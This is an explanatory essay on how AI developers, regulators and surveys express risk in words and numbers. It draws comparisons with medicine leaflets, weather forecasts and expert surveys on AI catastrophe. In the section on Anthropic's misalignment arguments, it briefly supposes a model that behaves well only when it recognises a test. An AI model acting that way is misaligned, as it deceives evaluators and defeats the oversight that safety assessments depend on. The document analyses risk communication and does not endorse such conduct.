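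Copying is good enough for many purposes, because a writer who prints "5–20%" wants readers to come away with that range, however they get it. Neither experiment measured whether readers then make better decisions. In *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, written for the European Food Safety Authority, Hart, Maxim and colleagues (2019) found limited evidence overall on how best to express uncertainty, and listed the effect on decisions among the subjects that still needed research. They sorted expressions of uncertainty into eight types, from unqualified conclusions to full probability distributions, but the academic papers they selected contained examples of only six. One of the missing two was the inconclusive assessment, which is close to what a developer gives when it writes "cannot rule out".

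Organisations often prefer words because numbers can suggest a precision that nobody has. Alan Barnes met this resistance in a Canadian intelligence unit, where from 2004 to 2011 he promoted adding numbers to probability words, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". By his account, analysts at first disliked the numbers, especially percentages, because readers might think they had been calculated scientifically. The analysts grew used to them, and the numbers drew more attention to the judgments they were making. The objection about false precision applies less to a range than to a single figure.

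Another remedy is to fit the official ranges to ordinary usage. Wintle and colleagues tried this using people's answers about what each phrase meant to them personally. They set the boundary between neighbouring phrases at the number people were equally likely to attach to either. The resulting scale was fairly close to ICD 203, but least so at the bottom, where people gave "almost no chance" higher numbers than the official 1–5%. The researchers suggest reserving some words for the most extreme probabilities, perhaps 0–1%. AI developers would need finer distinctions than that, because neither official scale has separate words for one in 200 and aviation's limit of one in a billion.

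### Why the same word gets different numbers

People also give the same probability word a higher number when they think the event it describes is common (has a high base rate). For example, "likely" snow suggests a higher probability in January than in October. Even weather forecasters, who are trained to link particular phrases with particular numbers, varied as much as anyone else when they met the phrases in other contexts, according to earlier research that Wintle and colleagues cite.

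Harris and Corner found in 2011 that severity also matters, with people reading the same phrase as a higher probability when the outcome was worse. An AI catastrophe would be about as bad as any outcome could be, which should raise the number readers assign, but nothing like it has ever happened, and that low base rate should lower the number. It is unclear which effect is stronger, and the answer may well differ between worried and sceptical readers.

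Existing beliefs probably account for some of that difference. Budescu and colleagues found that people's readings of the climate sentences correlated with their ideology and their beliefs about climate change. Wintle and colleagues found no such link between politics and best estimates, but they asked only how liberal or conservative people were, not what they thought about the foreign-policy matters in the sentences. They did find a moderate correlation (0.25) between skill with numbers and the overlap score. AI may be closer to the climate case, because many readers already have firm opinions about whether AI companies exaggerate danger or play it down. A reader who thinks companies play it down may treat "low" as the least the risk could be.

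Readers respond differently to positive and negative wording, even when the probability is the same. In the experiment by Wintle and colleagues, answers varied more for the two "unlikely" phrases than for the two "likely" ones, with standard deviations of about 21 points and 13 points. This may be because "likely" makes people think of how an event could happen, while "unlikely" makes them think of it not happening. In a 1999 study by Teigen and Brun, almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment with "some possibility" of working as endorsed one whose effectiveness was "quite uncertain", although other participants had given the two phrases the same probability.

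A developer that thinks a model is 10% likely to have a dangerous ability can write that it "cannot rule out" the ability or that the ability is "unlikely". Both are accurate, but the first phrase directs readers' attention to the chance that the model has the ability, and the second to the chance that it doesn't.

### The words in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic rated four threats in the summary of its February *Risk Report* (2026). It rated the risks from sabotage by its own models and from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from automated research "very low", and the risk from new kinds of weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Directly after the table of these ratings, it wrote that it believed "risks are low" for all four.

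That sentence is accurate if "low" includes "very low", as the IPCC's "likely" includes "very likely". A reader who takes "low" to begin where "very low" ends will think three of the four risks are higher than Anthropic rated them. The same ambiguity can make it unclear whether a risk has changed over time. In August, the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) described automated research as a risk that "stays at 'low'". This matches Anthropic's summary sentence from February but not the rating in its table.

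The February summary gives no probability for any of these phrases, although Anthropic had announced that its Risk Reports would "quantify risk across all our deployed models". A footnote on sabotage gives a number only for the size of the effect. It defines a "very large increase" in the likelihood of a global catastrophe as, for example, a proportional increase of 50% or more. Such an increase would raise a 2% chance to 3%, and a 0.02% chance to 0.03%. A reader cannot calculate the risk from this footnote without knowing the starting chance and the probability of the sabotage.

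The official scales don't supply the missing figure either. Their nearest term to "very low" is "very unlikely", which the IPCC defines as below 10% and ICD 203 as 5–20%. Few people would describe a 15% chance of contributing to a global catastrophe as very low, so Anthropic presumably had something much smaller in mind. "Not negligible" sets a lower limit without giving a number. One in 1,000 would fit the phrase, and many readers would say one in 100,000 does too.

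Anthropic's wording for this threat changed over ten months. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible", almost the same phrase as in February. In April 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from its model Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher" than for earlier models. In August, it changed the rating to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026).

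This shows readers that Anthropic thought the risk was growing, but not by how much. Suppose that "very low" runs from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, and "low" from one in 1,000 to one in 100. The change of word in August could reflect a rise from 0.09% to 0.11%, or a hundredfold rise from 0.01% to 1%. In April, the risk could have grown almost tenfold without the word changing, and readers would not know that it had grown if Anthropic had not added the comparison.

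The definition of the threat also changed between reports. In February, it included harm from a model's innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. By April, Anthropic had excluded "honest mistakes" and limited the threat to actions that were contrary to the principles it sets for Claude or otherwise plainly undesirable. Leaving out mistakes should lower the rating, all else being equal, so the remaining risk may have risen by more than the stated increase.

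Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) splits its argument about misaligned models, meaning models with goals or habits their developer did not intend, into many smaller claims, each with its own verbal probability. One claim, which appears as a heading, is that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour, and still unknown to the company, is "very unlikely". Four arguments support it. Experience with earlier models and the company's tests of the current ones each make such misalignment "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately bad training and a review of the training the models actually received each make it "somewhat unlikely".

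Whether those four add up to "very unlikely" depends on the numbers behind the words. Suppose that a reader starts at 50%, and that any one argument on its own would lower this to 30% if it supports "unlikely" and to 40% if it supports "somewhat unlikely". In odds, these are 3 to 7 and 2 to 3. If the arguments are independent, the reader can multiply the odds:

(3/7)² × (2/3)² = 4/49, a probability of about 7.5%.

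If the two phrases mean 20% and 30% instead, the result is about 1.1%, so a modest disagreement about their meaning changes the answer almost sevenfold. Whether the arguments are independent matters even more. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could undermine several of them at once. If all four were either sound or unsound together, the reader would have little reason to go below the 20% or 30% that a single argument gives.

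### What METR agreed with

METR has reviewed several of these ratings. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) agreed that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident. This was sound evidence about that model, but it would not apply to a more capable one.

In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August rating. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed. Their review was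 fairly light and relied entirely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but redacted nothing.

The reason for a low rating determines how long the rating will last. Take two invented developers whose models each have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe through misalignment:

| | Model is capable of it | Model is misaligned | Safeguards fail | Result |
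|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| Developer B | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.001 |

Both could truthfully call the risk low. If A's next model is 50% likely to be capable of causing the catastrophe and nothing else changes, A's risk rises to 5%, fifty times what it was. B's model was already fully capable, so the same kind of progress would not raise B's risk. Jurkovic and colleagues' explanation puts Anthropic closer to A, but a reader who sees only that METR agreed with "low" would not learn this.

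In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The two judgments are consistent because the first is about risk and the second is about a threshold.

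Outsiders eventually learned one of the numbers behind an AI company's wording. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in August Anthropic publicly reported that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The company had earlier defined its threshold for automated AI research as a doubling of the rate of progress. In the private version of the report, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and added that exceeding two overall seemed "plausible". METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was consistent with that figure, but would have been equally consistent with 1.3. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

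## What side-effect labels show about category names

AI developers have used tier names such as "High" and "Critical" for only a few years, but medicine regulators have used similar names for much longer. In 1998, the European Commission recommended five names for how often a medicine causes a side effect, from "very common" to "very rare", each with a published frequency range. Researchers have since repeatedly tested whether people read the names as regulators meant them. Most people don't, and they usually overestimate the risk.

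### The European scale

Every medicine in the European Union comes with a leaflet that lists its known side effects. Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues (2014), in *Words or numbers?*, give the Commission's scale for these lists:

| Name | People affected | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Very common | 1 in 10 or more | 10% or more |
| Common | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1–10% |
| Uncommon | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 0.1–1% |
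| Rare | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 0.01–0.1% |
| Very rare | fewer than 1 in 10,000 | below 0.01% |
| Not known | the available data do not allow an estimate | none |

The three middle categories each cover a tenfold range, so the scale has names for much smaller chances than the scales used in climate and intelligence reports do.

The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences proposed the scale in 1995. *People's Understanding of Verbal Risk Descriptors in Patient Information Leaflets* (Webster, Weinman and Rubin, 2017) reports that the proposal was not based on empirical evidence. Even so, in 2012 the scale's category names appeared in 76% of the leaflets for the 50 medicines that pharmacists in England and Wales dispensed most often.

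### Words against numbers

Knapp, Raynor and Berry (2004), in *Comparison of two methods of presenting risk information to patients*, tested two of the names on 120 people taking statins, which lower cholesterol, after heart surgery or a heart attack. Each person read about one side effect, either constipation or pancreatitis (inflammation of the pancreas). Half saw its frequency given as the official word and half as a percentage, and everyone then estimated how likely it was.

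| Side effect | Number shown | Average estimate from the number | Word shown | Average estimate from the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constipation | 2.5% | 8.1% | "common" | 34.2% |
| Pancreatitis | 0.04% | 2.1% | "rare" | 18.0% |

Patients who saw the word "common" gave an average estimate nearly 14 times the true figure, and those who saw "rare" gave one 450 times the true figure. Patients who saw numbers also guessed too high, by about three times for constipation and fifty times for pancreatitis. The pancreatitis result may not mean much, because if the four groups were equal, each had 30 people, and a single answer of 60% would have added two points to the average. It would take nine such answers to produce the 18% average for "rare".

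Büchter and colleagues pooled ten randomised trials of this kind. On average, people who saw the word gave higher estimates than people who saw the number, by 32 percentage points for "very common", 35 for "common", 11 for "uncommon" and 10 for "rare". Even among people who saw the number, only 9% to 50% gave the correct probability.

The words also made people less willing to take the medicine. On a six-point scale of how likely they were to take it or keep taking it, people who saw numbers scored higher than people who saw words, by 1.45 points for "very common" side effects, 0.90 for "common" and 0.39 for "rare". But most participants were only imagining that they needed the medicine, and they answered straight after reading. Two groups of British researchers ran all ten trials. Büchter and colleagues doubted that a change of wording alone would detectably affect what patients do.

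One experiment outside Europe supports that doubt. Cheung, Wee and colleagues (2010), in *Risk communication in clinical trials*, asked 240 cancer and arthritis patients in Singapore whether they would join an imaginary trial of a painkiller. About 35% of those who saw the side effects as frequencies were willing, compared with 33% of those who saw percentages and 36% of those who saw words. People weigh many things before joining a trial, so how the risks were described may have had too little effect to detect.

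### Five names, two meanings

An average can hide what most people think, so the survey by Webster and colleagues is a useful check. In 2016, they asked 1,003 adults in England to read statements such as "nausea is common" and say how many of 10,000 people taking the drug would be affected. They then compared each answer with the official range:

| Name | Within the range | Too high | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|
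| Very common | 77.9% | not possible | 22.1% |
| Common | 15.7% | 73.1% | 11.3% |
| Uncommon | 32.4% | 48.1% | 19.5% |
| Rare | 22.0% | 69.6% | 8.4% |
| Very rare | 11.6% | 88.4% | not possible |

The first and last rows exaggerate the difference between the names, because any answer from 1,001 to 10,000 was right for "very common", while only 0 or 1 was right for "very rare". "Common" is a fairer test, and nearly three-quarters of people overestimated it.

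The answers fell into two clusters, one for "very common" and "common" and the other for "uncommon", "rare" and "very rare". For mild side effects, 84% of people thought "very common" meant more than one in ten, and 81% thought the same of "common". Webster and colleagues got much the same result with scales built on "likely" and "chance". Even "fair chance" meant more than one in ten to 75% of people. Readers seemed to reduce every phrase to either "likely" or "not likely", so using different words would probably not help.

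Very small risks are particularly hard to put into words. Büchter and colleagues mention an earlier study in which the phrases people interpreted as the lowest probabilities were "rarely", at 7.5%, and "almost never", at 9.9%. The researchers suggest that no verbal label may be suitable for rare side effects.

People also disagree with one another about what these names mean. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies and found that "rare" meant about 10% on average and "common" about 59%. Individual answers ran from 0 to 80% for "rare" and from 10 to 100% for "common", so one patient can take "rare" to mean a higher frequency than another takes "common" to mean.

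### Printing the word with its number

Current European guidelines tell companies to print the frequency range beside the category name, as in "common (may affect up to 1 in 10 people)", which is better than the name alone. *A systematic review of factors associated with side‐effect expectations from medical interventions* cites two studies in which people who saw only words expected side effects to be more likely and more severe than people who saw both words and numbers did.

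It is less clear whether people would understand the risk better from the number alone. Knapp, Raynor and colleagues (2009), in *Communicating the Risk of Side Effects to Patients*, asked 187 users of a cancer charity's website to imagine taking tamoxifen, a cancer drug. One group saw the official words, another saw absolute frequencies (risk stated as a number of people, such as "less than 1 in 10 people"), and a third saw the word with a frequency band. The group shown absolute frequencies was the most accurate on two of the four side effects and rated the drug's risk to health lowest.

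A second tamoxifen experiment, with 134 people, varied the word and the type of number separately. In *Perceived risk of tamoxifen side effects*, Knapp, Gardner and colleagues (2010) found that absolute frequencies worked better than bands, again on two of four side effects. But adding the official word made people more accurate about pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The researchers concluded that a word might help with infrequent side effects, and that exact figures for every side effect might be harder to take in than a list under five headings.

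The largest trial found that the word did harm. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 339 people estimated the risk of side effects from paclitaxel, another cancer drug, using bands with or without the official word. The word raised the average estimate for every side effect, and four of the differences were statistically significant. Peter Knapp, who led the trial, cautioned in the University of York's *Judging the risk of medicine* (2015) that it was a single study of one medicine, with participants recruited online.

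These results suggest that printing a number beside a word removes part of the error the word causes, but that the word often still causes some error. How much is uncertain. Büchter and colleagues also found signs that a word weakens the effect of its number, but their evidence comes from an unplanned analysis of one trial of 100 people.

Absolute frequencies have compared well with words and bands, but their advantage over percentages is doubtful. *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects* found that frequencies made side effects seem more likely than percentages did in three of four scenarios. Participants also rated their own risk above the figure they had read. In two scenarios, this was partly because the answer scale accepted only whole percentages, while the stated risks were 0.1% and 0.01%.

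Even people who see the number can expect the side effect to happen to them. In a second paper from the same survey, Webster, Weinman and Rubin (2017) report that 45% of the 1,003 adults thought a "common" side effect was likely or very likely to affect them, although the text gave the official range, "up to 1 in 10", alongside the word. People who had correctly estimated what "common" meant in the other part of the survey were about as likely to expect the side effect as people who had not. Nobody saw the number without the word, so the survey cannot show how much of this was due to the word.

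The numbers did seem to help at the lower end of the scale. The share of people who thought a side effect "very unlikely" to affect them rose from 27% for "uncommon" to 49% for "rare" and 71% for "very rare". With the words alone, people had given almost the same answers for all three terms.

Yang and colleagues reviewed 28 reports up to July 2026 and have moderate confidence that verbal labels inflate perceived risk. They have low confidence in the evidence about behaviour, and they found no study showing that better wording had reduced medication errors or adverse reactions. They recommend stating risks as numbers and not letting a verbal label overshadow them. Most patients would probably approve, since a majority preferred numbers, alone or with words, in 10 of the 12 samples that Andreadis and colleagues examined.

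### Why the definitions do not stick

Doctors and pharmacists also misread the names, and being bad with numbers or never having seen the official scale explains their mistakes less well than it might explain patients'. Ziegler, Hadlak and colleagues (2013), in *Verständnis von nebenwirkungsrisiken im beipackzettel*, sent questionnaires to 1,000 German doctors, pharmacists and lawyers, about 600 of whom replied. Only 3.5% of the doctors gave the official meaning of "common", and fewer than 1% gave that of "rare". The pharmacists did best, with 5.8% and 1.9%. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the official definitions do not match the words' ordinary meanings.

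Readers who see a technical term such as "pancreatitis" know they may need to look it up. But they already know the everyday meaning of "common", so they have no reason to suspect that a regulator has given it a special definition. Even those who have read the definition must remember to use it instead of the everyday meaning.

"Common" also depends on an unstated comparison. A side effect that affects 2.5% of patients is common compared with most side effects, many of which affect fewer than one person in 1,000, but not compared with everyday problems such as colds. Regulators presumably had the first comparison in mind, though patients may make the second.

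Verbal labels also convey a judgment. In an account of a University of North Carolina study, researcher Sue Blalock said that side-effect information without numbers "conveys the gist that the medication can cause harm" and makes patients less willing to use it. Descriptions of benefits without numbers had the opposite effect. A patient who reads that nausea is "common" may take this as a warning, whatever percentage comes to mind.

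The Singapore patients' choice of labels may be another sign of this. Cheung and colleagues gave them five frequencies and asked which official name suited each. For one in 200, 45% chose "common" and 29% chose the official name, "uncommon". For one in 4,000, the most popular choice was "uncommon", though the official name is "rare". The most popular choice was one grade too high in both cases but correct for the other three frequencies.

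This seems to contradict the rest of the evidence, because someone who calls one in 200 "common" ought to read "common" as a small number. Cheung and colleagues warned on that basis that the official names could make side effects seem less frequent than patients would think them. But the two tasks may draw on different parts of a word's meaning. A patient given the figure one in 200 may decide that is a lot for a painkiller, while a patient given the word "common" may think of how often common things happen. Another possible explanation is that people given five options tend to spread their answers across all five. Either way, a writer cannot assume that readers will turn a word back into the number it came from.

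### What this suggests about "High" and "Critical"

"High" and "Critical" are also ordinary words, and their definitions are usually in a separate framework document. "High" needs a comparison, as "common" does. OpenAI's definition for biology compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021, but a reader might compare the model with its competitors or with a human expert. A reader who imagines the usual scale of low, medium and high will put the model at the top, but High has been the lower of OpenAI's two tiers since the company dropped "low" and "medium".

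In everyday use, "critical" suggests an emergency. A hospital patient in a critical condition may die, and a critical software flaw needs fixing at once. In OpenAI's framework, the word describes only what a model could do. The everyday meaning makes it easier to confuse capability with risk, as IBTimes UK did with ChatGPT Agent's High rating. If readers treat tiers as they treat side-effect names, they may also merge High and Critical into a single category of dangerous models, much as people in England merged "common" and "very common".

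Anthropic's "ASL-3" avoids this problem because it has no everyday meaning. But readers who do not know the term must rely on someone else's explanation, which can be wrong, as it was in Pastor's article linking ASL-3 to blackmail.

The medical evidence applies more directly to words for residual risk, which do describe a likelihood. If "almost never" can mean 10% to patients, some readers of Anthropic's reports may take "very low" to mean several per cent. The seriousness of the harm might lower their estimates. In the English survey, people gave lower numbers when the same word described a severe side effect such as a seizure than a mild one such as a headache, possibly because headaches are more familiar. Harris and Corner found the opposite, so we can't safely predict how people read "very low" when it describes a catastrophe that has never happened.

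### Where the comparison breaks down

Researchers can say that patients overestimate the risk of constipation because someone has counted how many patients get it, but nobody has such a count for AI-assisted catastrophes. A reader who takes "very low" to mean 3% may have misunderstood the developer, but no record of past cases can show that 3% is wrong. Under the rules of the European scale, most catastrophic AI risks would be labeled "not known". A developer that writes "low" is therefore giving a judgment where a leaflet would give no frequency. Adding a number would make that judgment clearer but would not add evidence for it.

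Side-effect rates are also less reliable than they look. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Drug Package Leaflets* explains that European leaflets do not state how often people not taking the drug have the same symptoms. If 10% of patients on a drug get headaches, and so do 8% of similar people without it, the drug accounts for only two of the ten percentage points. Some AI tests include this comparison. Anthropic's bioweapon-planning trial, for example, had an internet-only group, although it measured the quality of plans rather than the frequency of attacks.

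A more basic difference is that the tier names, unlike "common" and "rare", do not stand for frequencies. No percentage is equivalent to "High", so a developer cannot replace the word with a number as a leaflet can. The developer could print the probability that the model has the ability, such as the 60% in the invented example, but a reader might easily mistake that for the probability of an attack.

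## Why a percentage can be misread too

A percentage is less vague than a word like "rare", but "a 10% chance" still means little until readers know which event it refers to, over what period and under what conditions. They also need to know whether the figure comes from past cases or from someone's judgment. Even a chance of rain confuses many people, though they hear forecasts every day and can see whether it rains.

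### What a 30% chance of rain refers to

For *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (2005), Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues asked 750 people in five cities in autumn 2002 what the forecast in the title means. Participants chose the best and worst of three readings: rain in 30% of the region, rain for 30% of the time, or rain on 30% of the days like tomorrow. Meteorologists mean the last one, that when conditions are like today's, at least a trace of rain falls the next day in three cases out of ten.

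About two-thirds of respondents in New York chose the correct reading, a percentage of days, but only between a fifth and a third did in Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens. The most popular answer in those four cities was "30% of the time", and people there most often picked the correct reading as the worst of the three. One person in Milan called a percentage of days "most absurd". A few people in New York and Berlin thought the forecast meant that three in ten meteorologists expected rain.

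Anyone who chose "time" or "region" took the forecast to mean that it would definitely rain the next day, and that the only doubt was for how long or where. People can therefore misread a percentage as a yes-or-no claim as easily as they can misread a word that way.

Gigerenzer and colleagues say people misread the forecast because it leaves out its reference class, the set of cases or events to which a probability applies. They describe a psychiatrist who told patients they had a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem on the antidepressant Prozac. The psychiatrist meant that three to five of every ten patients would have a problem. Many patients thought something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters. They seemed less anxious once the psychiatrist instead told them how many of every ten patients would have a problem.

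The survey may exaggerate the confusion, because the odd phrase "30% of the days like tomorrow" could have put people off. In a 1980 study that Gigerenzer and colleagues discuss, 79 residents of Eugene, Oregon, chose from four options, two of them longer and more carefully worded. Only 3% thought the figure was the share of the time it would rain, and 3% the share of the area. But 56% thought it was the chance of rain somewhere in the forecast area, when it was the chance at any one point. Begley reports in *20% chance of rain, 100% chance of innumeracy* that psychologist Susan Joslyn, who later questioned 450 college students, said only about half the population knows what such a forecast means.

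Experience with rain probabilities helps little. Dutch forecasts had included them since 1975 and the Greek mass media did not report them, yet most people in both Amsterdam and Athens misunderstood them. The mistake did little harm. People who understood the forecast said they would take an umbrella at a 56% chance of rain on average, compared with 54% for those who chose "time" and 51% for those who chose "region".

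### A catastrophe defined with "or"

The definition of the event matters much more in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland. The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts, of whom 214 completed all three.

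The study covered 24 risks, from discrimination to weapons. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this for two scenarios. "Business as usual" assumed no further measures against AI risks, while "pragmatic mitigations" assumed reasonable, cost-effective ones.

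Harm counted as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilization, such as the collapse of democracy. Under business as usual, the average probability of catastrophic harm was 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. The average was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks.

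These invented numbers show how a 20% chance of catastrophe, defined this way, can include only a 2% chance of mass death:

| Outcome within five years | Invented chance |
|---|---|
| More than a million deaths, whatever else happens | 2% |
| Fewer deaths, but losses above $100 billion | 11% |
| Neither of those, but intangible harm on the scale of a civilization | 7% |
| None of the three | 80% |

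The outcomes are mutually exclusive, so the probabilities of the first three add up to 20%. A reader who takes that figure as the chance of a million deaths overstates it tenfold. But the same total could include a 15% chance of mass death, and the published averages don't show which split the experts had in mind. Some of the individual scores are suggestive, such as the 12.8% for false information, which is easier to imagine wrecking a democracy than killing a million people.

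Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have focused on one kind of harm, and that the three kinds may not be equally bad. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong in the same category as 100 million deaths. They first set the financial limit at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already cause more damage than that each year.

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opened by reporting a one-in-five chance that AI would gain "dangerous weapons capabilities" or cause "mass harm that could kill millions" in the next five years. The word "could" makes this hard to call false, but most readers will take one in five as the chance that millions die. The sentence also counts gaining the capabilities, even without harm, whereas the experts had estimated the chance of catastrophic harm from them. Axios gave the full three-part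 definition a few paragraphs later and noted that the figures assumed no change of course.

Axios described the other scenario less accurately. It reported that the chances "remained above 10%" with mitigations, but that was true of only five of the 24 risks. False information and the race between developers, two of the risks Axios had just listed, were not among the five. The figure for the race fell from 16.6% to about 7%.

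The researchers' own summaries are not much more careful. Their abstract illustrates "catastrophic" with deaths and monetary losses but leaves out intangible harm. The first finding listed in MIT's public summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, is that 18 of the 24 risks "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe. That wording makes the probability sound like a property of the risk, but the paper describes it as a summary of "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

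The average of a panel's estimates may also match no member's estimate. If three-quarters of a panel answered 5% and the rest answered 71%, the average would be 21.5%. The real panel was probably not split so neatly, but Saeri and colleagues report that its members differed sharply over how likely the catastrophic level was.

Readers also can't combine the 18 risks into one overall chance of catastrophe. If each risk had a probability of exactly 10% and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If they all happened together or not at all, that chance would be 10%. The researchers did not ask for a combined probability, and the categories overlap. For example, an AI-assisted bioweapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

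Earlier forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, at least 60 times lower than the study's highest figure. But the tournaments defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths. Their participants were also different, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with a good forecasting record do. We therefore can't use the two sets of numbers to measure how far the groups disagree about the same event.

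### The survey behind "a 5% chance of extinction"

AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, asked AI researchers about extinction in several slightly different ways. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the answers of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Each of them received one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

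| Cause named in the question | Period | People | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | None given | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | None given | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances | Next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more probable than extinction from AI advances overall. But the median estimate for it was twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, and people like round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%. The means are closer together than the medians. Naming a specific cause may also have made the disaster easier to imagine.

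Another question asked all respondents to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median chance they gave for an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, with extinction as the example, was again 5%. This figure is conditional on that assumption. Someone who answered 5% but thought there was only a 60% chance that such machines would ever exist would put the chance that they are built and lead to that outcome at 3%.

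According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines in January 2024 were all versions of the claim that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* left out disempowerment and reported a 5% chance that AI would "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". The median for the question about control was 10%, so Gizmodo had attached the number from one question to the event in another. It also presented the median as an opinion the researchers shared. Half of them had answered 5% or more, and between 41% and 51%, depending on the question, had answered at least 10%.

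Katja Grace, who leads the survey, accepts part of this criticism. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, she writes that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead if many participants had other catastrophes in mind, and that some evidence suggests they did. The survey results cannot separate human extinction from an outcome where people survive but permanently lose control of their future.

Other critics objected to the questions themselves. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective. He told Scientific American that some assumed very advanced AI would be built, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it, because the questions about extinction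 did not specify how it would happen.

AI Impacts gives good reasons to doubt that worried researchers skewed the result. The invitation did not mention risk, and about 95% of those who started the survey reached the end. The median was also 5% among people who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of very advanced AI. This does not answer van Erven's objection, though, because even a representative group can give unclear answers when the question is vague.

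In a related study, college graduates' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI were almost a million times lower when the researchers first gave them examples of rare events, such as a one in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". Grace replies that only one study has found this, and that a person who really believes 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. The point about rounding is fair, but if changing how the question is asked can move an estimate that far, many of those graduates probably had no settled number in mind. AI researchers may give steadier estimates, since they are more used to numbers.

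A different audience can also give a very different answer to almost the same question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that attendees at a Harvard event gave a median answer of about 50% before it began. They had chosen to attend, and they answered more than two years after the researchers. Their version of the question also added the word "unimpeded" and offered ranges as answers.

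A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI, and about 3% named existential risk. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam answers, "Our survey suggests not". But this 3% is a share of people, while the 5% is a probability. In the same way, a 30% chance of rain is different from 30% of meteorologists expecting rain. A researcher could think extinction 10% likely and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening.

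### Whose 10%, and by when?

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes this post and two replies from his former colleagues. Evan Hubinger, who leads work on alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote of extinction "or similarly bad outcomes".

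Two headlines mixed these statements together. *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (Chen, 2026) attributed Hubinger's number to Coxon and kept Coxon's earlier deadline. HotHardware's *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036* attributed the later deadline to Coxon and left out the number.

| Source | Chance | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon's post | None stated | End of the decade |
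| Hubinger's reply | Above 10% | Within the next decade |
| Chen's headline, on Coxon | 10% | 2030 |
| HotHardware's headline, on Coxon | None stated | 2036 |

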